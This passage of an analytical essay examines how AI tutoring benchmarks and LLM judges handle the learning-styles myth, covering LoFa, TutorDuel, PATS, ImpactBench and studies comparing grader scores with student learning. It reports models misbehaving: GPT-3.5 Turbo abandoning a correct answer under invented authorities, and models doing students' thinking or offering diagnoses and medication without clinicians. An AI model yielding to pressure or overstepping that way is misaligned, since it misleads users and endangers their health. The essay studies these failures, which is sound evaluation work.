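The difference had a one-sided p-value of 0.059, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05 but below the looser cutoff of 0.10 that Vaccaro and colleagues used. The direct evidence that students preferred matched texts to generic ones is even weaker. Students chose the matched version 15 times out of 24, and if each choice had been an independent coin toss, a result at least that high would occur about 15% of the time.

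Afterward, the students read their own profile and its opposite and chose the one that described them better. Fourteen of 23 picked their own, which is not significantly better than guessing. This isn't very surprising, because each profile was based on only one choice per scale.

Students did the scoring in this trial, which is an advantage over PACE. But they scored how much they liked a text, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not assess learning. At best, it suggests that GPT-4 can infer some of a student's taste in reading from four choices.

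In *Effects of Personalization in Large Language Model Tutors on Cognitive Load*, Karerwa, Rolon-Merette and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to place each of 40 participants in one of two categories derived from Felder and Silverman's scheme. The participants then studied three math topics with an AI tutor and took a short quiz after each to measure learning. In the personalized condition, the tutor adapted its tone, communication style and explanations to the participant's category. Quiz accuracy did not differ significantly between the personalized and non-personalized conditions.

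The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a real benefit. If it compared two groups of 20, an effect had to be very large, about 0.9 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If each person tried both conditions, an effect about half that size would have been enough. The quizzes came right after the lessons, so they provide little evidence of what participants remembered later.

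Karerwa and colleagues did find that participants' pupils dilated less with the personalized tutor, a sign of lower mental effort. Three behavioral measures also trended toward more active engagement. An easier explanation might leave students with more attention for the math, but it might also let them think less hard. Karerwa and colleagues leave open whether the change would improve learning over time. A benchmark could reasonably measure effort, as long as it did not count lower effort as better learning.

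Outside an experiment, a tutor would usually have to infer the student's learning style from conversation. Four models from OpenAI and Google were tested on this task using 1,650 problem-solving exchanges with 153 university students. They performed best at distinguishing sensing learners from intuitive ones, performed poorly at distinguishing active learners from reflective ones, and often chose whichever label was most common. Giving the models examples improved their classification of visual and verbal learners but did not reliably remove the bias toward the most common label.

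A model with that bias can still score well. If 80% of the students in a class are classified as visual learners, a model that labels everyone visual is right 80% of the time without distinguishing between students. In a related eye-tracking experiment, explanations that matched students' profiles were associated with more coordinated reading and lower mental effort, but the experiment did not establish that students learned more.

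### When tests reward opposite answers

A draft scorecard for AI in Dutch education, begun in April 2026, lists support for different learning styles as a requirement for models, along with safety, low cost and a good fit with the curriculum. The draft includes no test for this support, and nobody has yet scored a model on it. A tool could meet the criterion by offering every student text, audio and diagrams, which would be useful for many reasons, or by labeling students and giving each of them only one format.

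By contrast, the developers of TheTeacher.AI, a chatbot for schoolteachers in Sierra Leone, instructed it not to refer to visual, auditory or kinesthetic learning styles, on the grounds that there is no credible evidence for them. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023) reprints the instructions. A metric that rewards adapting to those styles would probably penalize the chatbot for following them.

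The LoFa benchmark, introduced in *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), treats the matching hypothesis as false. It tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when someone argues against it, using 1,952 questions with about ten misleading arguments for each. The model first has to answer the question correctly and keep that answer when given the false claim without any argument. It is then given up to three rounds of argument, and its score is the share of questions on which it never switches to the wrong answer.

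In a published example, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question about whether people learn faster when information comes in their preferred learning style. It correctly chose the answer that studies do not support learning-style theories. Its opponent then cited several invented authorities, including a Harvard psychologist's supposed finding that matching instruction to learning style raises scores by 47%. The model changed its answer to "Don't know," and after the third round it agreed that some people learn best by seeing, some by hearing and some by doing.

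LoFa tests whether models stick to the evidence, not whether they teach well, so it can score responses with an answer key and needs no students. Its answer on learning styles is reasonable, but a little stronger than the evidence supports, given the positive average in the 2024 meta-analysis. LoFa does not count "Don't know" as a failure, which leaves some room for a more cautious answer.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* introduces TutorDuel, a benchmark that measures how well a system finds out what a student likes. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or an analogy. A language model playing the student reads both answers and chooses one. The system doesn't see the student's profile and has 24 questions to work out the student's preferences. A score of 0 means it did no better than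 picking styles at random, and 100 means it always showed the two answers the student would like best. The best system scored between 44 and 48 with new students and topics.

The only human judgments came from two of the researchers, who predicted the described student's choice in 204 comparisons. The model's choices matched their predictions 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more often than the two researchers agreed with each other (70%). This is decent evidence that the model simulates the student about as well as these two people could. It doesn't show whether students learn, and the researchers warn that students may not learn best from the style they prefer. They advise anyone who deploys such a tutor to measure learning as well, and to let students see and change the teaching style.

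A model could do well on both LoFa and TutorDuel, since it can reject the matching hypothesis and still draw a diagram for someone who wants one. The conflict arises when a test rewards a tutor for accepting the hypothesis. Suppose a student says, "I'm a visual learner, so please explain fractions with a picture." One tutor agrees that visual learners need pictures and draws a pie. Another draws the same pie and adds that pictures of fractions help most people. A judge using PACE's criteria would probably prefer the first reply, because it openly considers the student's learning style. The second is better by LoFa's standard. The winner in TutorDuel would depend on whether the student minds being corrected.

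The same model can also give opposite answers in different settings. Richter and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were better than people at recognizing common myths about the brain and learning when asked directly whether a statement was true. But the models often failed to point out the same myths when a request was based on them, such as a teacher asking for resources for "my visual learners." Telling the models to rely on scientific evidence helped little, while telling them to correct unsupported assumptions helped considerably.

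An LLM judge is in much the same position as a model answering that teacher. Its instructions presuppose that adapting to learning styles is good, so it only has to judge whether the tutor did so. A model that answers LoFa's question correctly could therefore still reward matching when it acts as a judge.

### Matching by personality

Some researchers now match tutoring to personality instead. Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built a system called PATS around the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They drew up a list of 17 teaching strategies from earlier research and linked them to high or low levels of each trait. For example, an anxious student gets reassurance that mistakes are normal, and an easily distracted one gets small steps and frequent short quizzes. Before the tutor replies, PATS picks a trait to respond to,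 chooses a suitable strategy and plans how to use it.

Rooein and colleagues first had 110 students at a high school in Verona take a personality test and use a GPT-4o tutor for help with essays. In 281 chats, the tutor mostly just answered questions, whatever the student's personality. Rooein and colleagues say that another study with students would have been the strongest test of PATS, but that they lacked the time and access to run one. Instead, they had a language model play third graders with 32 personality profiles, who talked with the tutor about pictures and stories.

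Rooein and colleagues compared PATS with two other tutors. One had only basic teaching instructions, while the other also had information about the student's personality but no list of strategies. Three language models compared the conversations and significantly preferred PATS to both. Educators hired online did too, but they agreed poorly with one another, and only 42% passed the attention checks. The researchers therefore recruited four experienced teachers to make more detailed comparisons. The teachers also favored PATS over both other tutors on all five criteria, which included motivation, empathy and how well the tutor suited the student's personality.

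There is a good case for this approach. The Big Five are among the best-established traits in psychology, so the attribute claim is much better supported than it is for learning styles. Many of the strategies are sensible, and experienced teachers' preferences are more informative than a single model's. The comparison with a tutor that knew the student's personality is also fair, because it suggests that the strategies added something beyond a description of the student. Rooein and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may not capture real learners and call for research on long-term learning.

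But the benefit claim has the same gap as before, because much of the research behind the strategies relates personality to motivation, achievement or preferences. As with learning styles, a trait can predict a student's grades without determining which lessons suit that student. One of the list's sources, Massa and Mayer's 2006 study, found no benefit from matching help screens to verbal and visual learners.

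The design also cannot separate the effect of matching strategies to students' personalities from the effect of good teaching in general. Encouragement made up 38% of the strategies PATS used and step-by-step support another 21%, and both might help most students. Neither rival tutor used the same strategies but mismatched them to students' personalities. If teachers had liked PATS just as much with the personality profiles of calm and anxious students swapped, the profiles would have contributed nothing.

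PATS starts from personality, which is better measured than learning styles, but its simulated students still act out a script, and its judges assess whether the tutor suits the personality in that script. To find out whether the matching helps, researchers would need to test for a crossover in real students, as with learning styles.

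## Why agreement among graders does not show that a behavior helps

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and its partners released in 2026, is a much bigger project than PACE or PATS, and its developers checked the grading more thoroughly. Their checks are good evidence that an LLM judge can recognize the behaviors it grades but, as the developers acknowledge, almost no evidence that those behaviors help people.

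### How ImpactBench produces a score

The project began at a workshop of 80 experts in October 2025. Its purpose is to test whether a model's behavior supports or undermines human flourishing, including people's health, learning, relationships and ability to make their own decisions. MIT Media Lab describes a process with five main steps:

1. Researchers collect constructs from two sources: submissions by outside experts, and existing benchmarks and lists of harms.
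2. A language model drafts metrics for each construct, and researchers review the drafts. A positive metric names a behavior that models should show, and a negative metric names one that they should avoid.
3. Language models write six scenarios for each metric: three situations, each with a teenage version and an adult version. Every scenario gives the user a goal and a hidden aim that will put pressure on the tested model.
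4. Another model plays the user and talks with the tested model over several turns. It raises certain points at set moments and otherwise responds freely.
5. An LLM judge reads the conversation and decides whether the behavior is present.

Experts then review samples of the scenarios, conversations and verdicts.

The current suite has 809 metrics, 460 positive and 349 negative. With six scenarios per metric and ten models, that makes 48,540 conversations.

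The models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviors (positive tests) but only 53.1% of the tests for avoiding undesirable ones (negative tests). They did well on privacy and security, passing 80.6% of the positive tests and 72.8% of the negative ones. Learning and skill development was the weakest area, at 45.9% and 16.3%, partly because models often did students' thinking for them. In physical health, they passed 72.9% of the positive tests but only 34.9% of the negative ones, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medication without involving a clinician.

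Some failures appeared only after several turns. One model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when the user pressed for a definite answer. A test that graded only the first reply would have missed this.

The main finding was the opposite in an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 375 metrics and 14 models. MIT Media Lab reported that every model was better at avoiding harmful behavior than at showing beneficial behavior, by 3.9 to 21.6 percentage points. The judge was about as consistent then as it is now. Both the metrics and the models have changed since, so it's hard to know what caused the reversal. But a consistent judge doesn't guarantee that the main finding will hold when the metrics change.

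### What the checks test

Several of the checks use kappa, a measure of how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

In one check, the majority verdict of an outside panel of experts matched the judge's verdict 83.3% of the time. The kappa was 0.667, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chance alone would therefore have produced a match about half the time, since (0.833 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) is about 0.667.

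The developers measured agreement among the panel's members with Krippendorff's alpha. Its scale is similar to kappa's, and it is unrelated to the Cronbach's alpha that psychologists use for questionnaires.

The table sorts the main checks by the claim on which they bear.

| Check | Result | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers compared each drafted metric with its source | They reviewed every metric | Scoring |
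| Experts rated how well scenarios tested their metrics | 75.9% good or very good | Scoring |
| Experts rated how realistic the conversations were | 81.4% realistic | Transfer |
| Experts reviewed the judge's verdicts | Agreed in 80.5% of assessments, disagreed in 6.9% | Scoring |
| The judge graded the same conversations three times | Unanimous on 82.5%, kappa 0.731 | Scoring |
| Researchers compared the outside panel's majority with the judge | Matched in 83.3% of cases, kappa 0.667 | Scoring |
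| Researchers compared the panel's members with one another | Alpha from 0.121 to 0.538, depending on the metric | Scoring |
| Researchers resampled the metrics and left out one benchmark at a time | Groups of similar models held, but some neighbors in the ranking switched places | Scoring |

Most of these results are respectable. The weakest is the agreement among the panelists, which was barely better than chance on at least one metric. Their majority could still match the judge, because a majority can be clear even when many people dissent. But if experts can't agree on whether a behavior is present, it may be poorly defined. The developers used the panel's responses to refine contested constructs.

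The three repeated verdicts check reliability, since the same model graded the same conversations each time. Using a different judge is a harder test. In the earlier version, results from different judges had a rank correlation of 0.61.

Only the realism ratings are relevant to the transfer claim, and they provide limited support for it. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and experts thought 70.9% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The developers therefore warn that a score does not estimate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. Products also have their own instructions, memory and safeguards, which can change how a model behaves.

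The invented tutoring metric depends on a hidden trait of the user, but none of the checks tests the attribute claim. Many metrics don't need such a test because the behavior they measure doesn't depend on a hidden trait. For example, a model can recommend professional help to someone in a crisis without knowing what kind of learner that person is.

None of them provides evidence for or against the benefit claim either, although every metric depends on it. The developers call their metrics "behavioral proxies" and say that a model can pass a metric for supporting users' agency without making anyone more autonomous. They describe linking scores to real outcomes as an essential next step.

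This caution is easy to miss in the public results. The main chart colors an area green if a model consistently "supports" it and red if the model consistently "undermines" it. A one-page "AI Nutrition Label" grades each model on the beneficial behaviors it promotes and the harmful ones it avoids. On the project's home page, MIT Media Lab quotes the investor Vinod Khosla as saying that intelligent legislation requires such a label. A food label relies on separate research into how salt and sugar affect people's health, and a label for AI models needs similar research into how each behavior it grades affects people.

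### The learning-style metric in the pipeline

Suppose someone tried to add an invented metric to ImpactBench: "The tutor adapts its explanation to the student's learning style." ImpactBench publishes its metrics with their sources and transcripts, so anyone can check what the suite contains. We use the invented metric to find out which step of the process would stop such a metric.

An experienced teacher submits the metric. MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission* requires her to define the construct, point to any literature on it, explain how it relates to constructs already in the project, and justify its relevance to human flourishing with empirical citations. She also supplies a yes-or-no question for the LLM judge and examples of replies that do and do not show the behavior.

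The justification is the best place to stop the metric because no other part of the process requires evidence of a benefit. A reviewer who knew the experiments on matching instruction to learning styles would probably reject the submission. But the teacher could fill in the form honestly and still make a strong case by citing a 2005 meta-analysis by Lovelace, which concluded that matching students' learning styles "improved academic achievement."

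That meta-analysis tested the Dunn and Dunn scheme. According to *How Common Is Belief in the Learning Styles Neuromyth* (Newton and Salvi, 2020), critics pointed out in 2007 that the vast majority of its studies were dissertations supervised by Dunn and Dunn. By August 2020, Google Scholar listed 292 citations of the meta-analysis and 38 of the rebuttal. The teacher could easily find the meta-analysis without coming across the rebuttal, and the form does not require her to look for evidence against her construct.

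A submitter may not need a study to support learning styles. The project's main page allows submitters to rely on "established domain knowledge" instead of empirical evidence, and many teachers would say that learning styles qualify. The submission page also accepts research showing that people "respond systematically" to a behavior. Students who reliably enjoy lessons in their favorite format meet that criterion, whether or not they learn more.

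The metric could also enter the benchmark without anyone proposing it. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, the software's documentation, describes a first phase that generates metrics from a benchmark's name and description. If the description were "tutoring that adapts to the individual student," a language model could easily draft an item about learning styles, since Richter and colleagues found that models often go along with this myth when a request assumes it. Researchers would then check the draft against its source, and adapting to a student's learning style looks like a faithful example of adapting to the student.

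A learning-styles metric would easily pass the later steps. In a test scenario, a simulated 15-year-old might say she is a visual learner, then push the tutor for a quick answer in plain text. Experts would correctly rate this as a good test of the metric. A diagram is easier to spot than respect for someone's autonomy, so the judge's kappa could well be higher than 0.731, and the outside panel's members would probably agree with one another more than they did on the real metrics.

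A benchmark team that revises or drops the metrics on which graders disagree will tend to keep metrics for behaviors that are easy to see, whether or not those behaviors help anyone.

A psychologist on the outside panel might make the valuable objection that matching teaching to learning styles doesn't work. But the panel reviewed only 18 metrics, about 2% of the suite, so it probably wouldn't see this one. Its published results also cover whether the judge's verdicts were right and whether the examples were adequate, and an objection to the whole idea fits neither category.

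The last chance to stop the metric comes after publication. The developers say that experts and communities can have metrics refined or retired when new evidence emerges, and publishing every definition makes it much easier for critics to find mistakes. But Pashler and colleagues published their review, the main evidence against matching, in 2008, so the problem would be that nobody involved had looked it up.

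The metric could therefore fail when the team reviews the submission or when the public reads the results. Both steps need someone who knows the research, and agreement between graders cannot replace that person.

One bad metric would have little effect on a model's overall score, because it would be one of 461 positive metrics. A model that always passed it would have a positive score about 0.2 percentage points higher than if it never did. The bigger risk is that developers would train models to pass it, since the project encourages companies to test models before release and track how individual behaviors change between versions.

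### How much an expert's endorsement is worth

A benchmark team could ask experienced teachers to approve each metric about teaching, but this would almost certainly fail to screen out learning styles. Newton and Salvi combined surveys of more than 15,000 educators in 18 countries, conducted between 2009 and early 2020. They found that 89.1% agreed that people learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style. Agreement ranged from 58% to 97.6% across the samples that asked the question.

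If a benchmark team picked five of these educators at random, there would be about a 99% chance that most of them believed in matching and about a 56% chance that all five did. A larger panel would be even more likely to have a mistaken majority. Adding people helps when their errors are independent and each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but it makes things worse when most of them share the same mistake.

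None of the surveys used a random sample, and most asked about matching with a statement that is easy to misread. In 21 of the samples, respondents also judged a similar statement, that people have *preferences* for how they receive information, which is plainly true. Agreement with the two statements differed by less than 3 percentage points on average, so many teachers may not have noticed the difference between them.

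In two small studies, researchers explained what matching instruction to learning styles means before asking teachers whether they agreed with it, and only 63.5% did. These teachers worked in higher education, where belief may be lower. But even if 63.5% holds for all educators, a random panel of five would have a majority in favor of matching about 74% of the time.

The belief does not seem to be dying out. In Newton and Salvi's review, 95.4% of trainee teachers agreed with matching, compared with 87.8% of qualified teachers, although the difference was not statistically significant. *Belief in neuromyths among primary school teachers* (2025) covered 1,257 teachers in 11 countries. Sparks (2025), in *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning*, reports that learning styles were one of five misconceptions that at least three-quarters of these teachers believed.

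Most teachers in the newer survey said they had learned about such myths in formal training or professional development. This makes their agreement less informative, because people who learned the same thing from similar courses did not reach their views independently, and even a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than the courses did.

Teaching experience doesn't necessarily correct the belief in learning styles. Kristin Simmers, a learning sciences researcher, told Sparks that teachers who add videos and hands-on activities because of learning styles may see a real improvement, which they can easily credit to matching lessons to students' styles.

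A benchmark team's choice of experts matters a great deal. Felder, whose questionnaire sorts students by learning style, wrote in 2020 that critics are correct that matching instruction to those styles has "no rigorous research support." A panel that had read the experiments would probably agree with him. But choosing reviewers for their general knowledge may not be enough. In *Prevalence of educational myths among Ecuadorian teachers* (2025), teachers who knew more about the brain believed fewer myths about instruction but *more* myths about the brain.

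A benchmark team could also show reviewers the research before asking for their opinion. In four studies that Newton and Salvi reviewed, belief in matching fell from 78.4% to 37.1% after training on the evidence. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the trainers wanted. Even so, a vote taken after reviewers have seen the evidence is more informative than one taken before.

Teachers' judgment is still valuable for other parts of a benchmark. Teachers know what students ask and which mistakes are common, and they can recognize a confusing explanation or a simulated conversation that doesn't sound real. But everyday teaching rarely lets them compare similar students taught with and without a behavior, which is the comparison needed to show that the behavior helps.

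### What other benchmarks check

ImpactBench's developers did more checking than most benchmark developers. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. The benchmarks covered subjects such as reasoning, computer programming and alignment.

Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the thing being measured has many definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

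Of the benchmark papers reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The bar was low, since a paper counted if the benchmark's creators suggested that their design better captured what users want. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed with an average kappa of 0.524.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

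- define the phenomenon
- measure only that phenomenon
- choose a representative set of tasks
- acknowledge the limitations of reused data
- prepare for contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyze the errors that models make
- justify the benchmark's construct validity

Each recommendation has a short checklist, but no item requires showing that the measured behavior benefits anyone. The closest part of the last recommendation is for benchmark builders to justify the relevance of their benchmark "with real-world applications." A designer could do this for the learning-style metric by pointing out that millions of students use AI tutors and that many teachers want lessons to suit each student's style.

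The rest of the list wouldn't necessarily catch the problem either. The designer could define the phenomenon as "adapting an explanation to a stated learning style," write varied scenarios, keep some of them secret, report margins of error, and study the cases in which tutors failed to adapt, yet still be measuring a useless behavior.

The outcome changes if the designer defines the phenomenon as "good teaching." Bean and colleagues also ask for a clear rationale connecting the tasks and metrics to the definition, so the designer would have to explain why matching counts as good teaching. A careful answer would lead to the experiments. The checklist can therefore expose the problem, but only if the definition includes the benefit.

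This is a gap only for some benchmarks. Bean and colleagues demonstrate their recommendations with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It tests whether models can solve such problems, so nobody needs to prove that a correct answer improves someone's life. Builders of public-interest evaluations need to add to the list the question of whether the behavior they score helps people.

### Comparing grades with what students learned

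One way to test a grader is to compare its scores with an outcome that no grader decides. Two studies did this with recordings of American fourth- and fifth-grade math classes. The teachers were human, not AI tutors, but the graders' task resembled an LLM judge's. They read what the teacher and students said, then scored the teaching against a written description.

The recordings come from a three-year research project that also collected experts' ratings and students' test results. Researchers used the test results to calculate each teacher's "value added," an estimate of how much more or less the students learned in a year than expected from their earlier scores and circumstances. This measure is noisy and covers a whole year of teaching instead of a single lesson, but it is based on what students learned rather than on observers' opinions.

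In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave transcripts of these lessons to 16 leading language models. The models rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher managed behavior and dealt with students' mistakes. Hardy and Kim then compared the models' ratings with those of trained experts and with the teachers' value added.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well a model's ratings of lessons agreed with student learning. A pair of lessons is in the same order if the one the model rated higher came from the teacher whose students learned more. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, with an adjustment for ties. If 55% of pairs were in the same order and 45% in the opposite order, tau would be 0.10. A negative tau means that the model tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students learned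 less.

The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the experts' ratings. The models' ratings of different aspects of teaching also tended to rise and fall together more than the experts' did, much as Thorndike's raters in 1920 gave teachers they admired high marks for everything. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models' ratings reflect a common general impression of good teaching, perhaps because the models were trained on similar text. Teachers who took similar training courses may share their belief in matching for a similar reason.

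This shared impression was a poor guide to learning. Models whose ratings agreed more with the experts' did not match students' gains any better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to those gains. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models were unanimous, the match with students' learning often got worse, although many benchmark designers would expect this step to remove mistakes. Giving more weight to models that had done well on tests of teaching knowledge didn't help either.

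Switching to a better model or prompt is unlikely to solve the problem. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only about 15% of the variation in the error. Much of the rest depended on the particular combination of model, prompt and lesson.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because they read parts of transcripts while the experts watched videos. The experts' ratings are imperfect too. Hardy (2025) warns in *All that Glitters* that the usual measures of rating quality can miss errors in human ratings. Even allowing for both problems, we cannot safely assume that models are right when they all agree.

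The other study, *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025), had a more encouraging result. Hardy trained specialized models on the experts' ratings instead of asking general-purpose models to grade. The full set of recordings covered 1,762 lessons by 317 teachers, with more than 10,000 students. The models learned to score 25 aspects of teaching, 12 general and 13 specific to math. The best models reached correlations above 0.65 with the experts on the general aspects. On the math aspects, they agreed with the experts better than the experts, on average, agreed with one another.

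Hardy then compared the models' scores at different stages of training with the teachers' value added. Taken together, the 25 scores matched students' gains better as the models agreed more with the experts. Agreement with experts can therefore be a sign that a grader's scores reflect something useful, at least when the experts are carefully trained and the grader learns from many of their ratings.

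But this did not hold for the individual scores. On some aspects of teaching, a model's scores became less closely related to students' learning as the model got better at imitating the experts. Hardy concludes that perfect agreement with experts may not be the best goal for a tool meant to predict what students learn.

The combined result looked better partly because of the statistical method. It weights the 25 scores to match students' gains as closely as possible, so scores that don't improve the match can get little weight. A match is therefore easier to find for the whole set than for any one score, but this doesn't explain why the match improved during training.

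The difference matters for a benchmark like ImpactBench, which publishes a result for every metric. Its overall scores could track real benefits to people even if some individual metrics did not, and training a model on one of those metrics would not help users. Even if a metric did track students' learning, the behavior it rewarded might not cause that learning. If the best teachers had all taken a course that recommended matching lessons to learning styles, they might mention learning styles more often than other teachers do. A metric that rewarded such remarks would then predict students' gains, even though the remarks did not contribute to them.

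## Screening a behavior before a benchmark rewards it

A benchmark team can catch a bad metric with the least effort before anyone writes scenarios for it, by asking what evidence shows that the behavior helps people. Researchers have published several frameworks for deciding whether a test of AI supports the conclusions people draw from it. None deals with exactly this problem, but a team can build a screen from parts of them.

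### What the published frameworks can catch

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start with the claim someone wants to make about an AI system, because both the strength and the kind of evidence needed depend on it. If a model can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is a small step to claim that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Claiming that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much larger step and needs much stronger evidence.

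| What the claim is about | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The same thing the test measures | The test covers the right material, and the results hold in other settings |
| Something else that people can measure directly | The same evidence, plus proof that test scores predict the other thing |
| An ability that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning | Good coverage, results that hold elsewhere, and scores that agree with other measures of the ability and differ from measures of other abilities |

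The learning-style metric directly measures whether a tutor adapts to a stated learning style, so it can support a claim limited to that behavior. To claim that the tutor helps students learn, a designer has to show that higher scores predict more learning. Nobody has shown this for the metric, so applying the framework would reveal the problem, as long as the designer stated the claim about learning openly.

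The framework could still miss two problems. A score can predict learning even when the behavior it measures doesn't cause learning. And Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the abilities of AI systems, so a designer could follow their advice without asking whether *students* have learning styles. Salaudeen and colleagues themselves write that no single checklist can settle validity, and that AI research still lacks the networks of predictions that Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

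*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) works out what a test has to include before anyone builds it. The designer states the capability, identifies the theory behind it, and derives what a system would need in order to have it. The designer then checks the test, which fails if a system without the capability can pass by getting similar results in another way.

Kalaitzidis applies this procedure to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI that learns on its own from experience. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and measuring how many hours of exposure the system needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on such tests without learning from feedback as it goes. A better test would also cut off the feedback. If the system did just as well without it, feedback was not what made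 it improve.

The same idea works for tutors. A tutor that draws a diagram for everyone seems to adapt whenever the student happens to be a "visual learner." To find out whether it really adapts, a team can change or remove the student's profile and see whether the explanation changes. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, did something similar with 75 real tutoring scenarios. They removed details such as the student's errors from the prompt and compared the resulting advice. The models they tested, which are now old, showed limited sensitivity to those details, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*

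A tutor that truly adapts to learning styles would pass this kind of test even if the adaptation were useless. Kalaitzidis checks whether a test fits the theory behind a claim, not whether the theory is true, and acknowledges that the procedure produces only candidate criteria, which still need empirical testing.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the scores of many models on many tests to estimate which capabilities the tests measure. Psychologists do this for people with factor analysis, but larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so the main "capability" that factor analysis finds mostly reflects size. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size, but their method ignores measurement error. Kearns combines the two methods by assuming that a model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its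 scores, with some error. On public leaderboard data, this combination fit better than factor analysis alone and predicted scores on new tests more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

A benchmark team could use Kearns's method to find out whether its "personalization" items measure one skill, several skills or mainly the size of the model. The team would first need scores from many models, so the method comes too late for a screen. The method also uses no data about people. If ten items on learning styles all measured the same skill very well, the method would show that the skill was well measured, whether or not it helped students.

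Designers can also use a worksheet from *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing language benchmarks, to define each capability and explain how it relates to the benchmark's intended use. Like Bean and colleagues' checklist, the worksheet would expose the flaw in the learning-style metric only if the designer counted better learning as part of that use.

### A screening procedure

The procedure below combines parts of these frameworks with Kane's advice to write out the argument behind a score and with Pashler and colleagues' conditions for a fair experiment. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

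1. Name the outcome for people, such as how much students remember a month later. "Better tutoring" is too vague, because a designer can define it as whatever the metric already rewards.
2. State the causal claim, including what would happen without the behavior. The comparison should be with a realistic alternative. For matching, that means giving everyone the best single method.
3. Name any trait of the user on which the behavior depends.
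4. If there is such a trait, ask for evidence that a tutor can measure it.
5. Ask for an experiment that could have shown that the behavior doesn't help. If the behavior depends on a trait, the experiment also has to show that people who differ in the trait do best with different treatment.
6. Check the scoring. Graders should agree, and a tutor that ignores the user should fail.
7. Check that models behave the same way with real users, who may leave out information that a test scenario supplies.
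8. Decide whether to admit, rename, provisionally admit or reject the metric.

A team can rename a metric when the behavior it rewards has some value, but not the value the name suggests. It can admit a metric provisionally when the behavior probably helps and would do little harm if it didn't. The team should then label the metric as provisional, leave it out of the overall score and set a date to review the evidence.

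The team does the reading before the grading because reading takes less work. If it had already written scenarios and trained graders, it might also be reluctant to discard the metric.

The learning-style metric would get the following verdicts.

| Step | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Clear: students learn more |
| Causal claim | Clear: matching beats the best single method for everyone |
| User trait | A lasting learning style |
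| Measuring the trait | Weak |
| Experiment | Fails |
| Scoring | Passes for pictures and speech, doubtful for schemes such as Kolb's |
| Real use | Unknown |
| Decision | Reject |

A designer who wanted to keep something from the metric could replace it in at least three ways.

### Honoring a request for a format

The simplest replacement is "The tutor uses the format the student asks for." When a student asks for a diagram, the tutor draws one. When a student with dyslexia asks for an audio version, the tutor provides one if it can.

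The outcome is that students get the kind of explanation they want, which requires no theory of how they learn. The request is in the conversation, so the tutor doesn't need to measure a hidden trait. Graders can easily check the result, although the team should find out how often real students make such requests. The metric passes if its name describes what it measures. It belongs under a heading such as "respects the user's choices," and a team that listed it under "improves learning" would have to return to the question of evidence.

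Satisfying a preference may have value of its own. People enjoy some explanations more than others, and a student doesn't need a randomized trial to justify asking for a picture. This is a good reason to reward tutors for honoring requests, but it doesn't support the original metric, which rewards them for acting on a label. A self-described visual learner may still want written steps when fixing a computer program, and the tutor can find out by asking.

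The objection sometimes includes the further claim that students who like their lessons will study more and therefore learn more. That could be true, but it needs its own evidence. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a tutoring system, Ruffle&Riley, that made students more engaged without producing a significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

A student's preference can also conflict with learning, as Felder believed it did for students who preferred lectures that began with general principles. The tutor can then do as the student asks and briefly suggest an alternative, and the metric should give that reply full credit. A benchmark should report satisfaction and learning separately and let schools and families decide how to weigh them, because that is a question of values.

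### Adapting to what the student already knows

A more ambitious replacement is "The tutor adapts to what the student already knows." Here the outcome is learning, and the trait is the student's knowledge of the topic, which a tutor can measure directly with a few questions. The trait doesn't have to be stable, because knowledge is supposed to change as the student learns and the tutor can ask again.

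The tutor in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the difficulty of a student's next practice problem based on how the student has been doing. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reports an experiment in which high school students used it for five months, and adaptive practice led to better results than a fixed sequence of problems on a final exam taken without the tutor. This is much better evidence than a judge's opinion of the tutor, because the students had to show what they could do alone.

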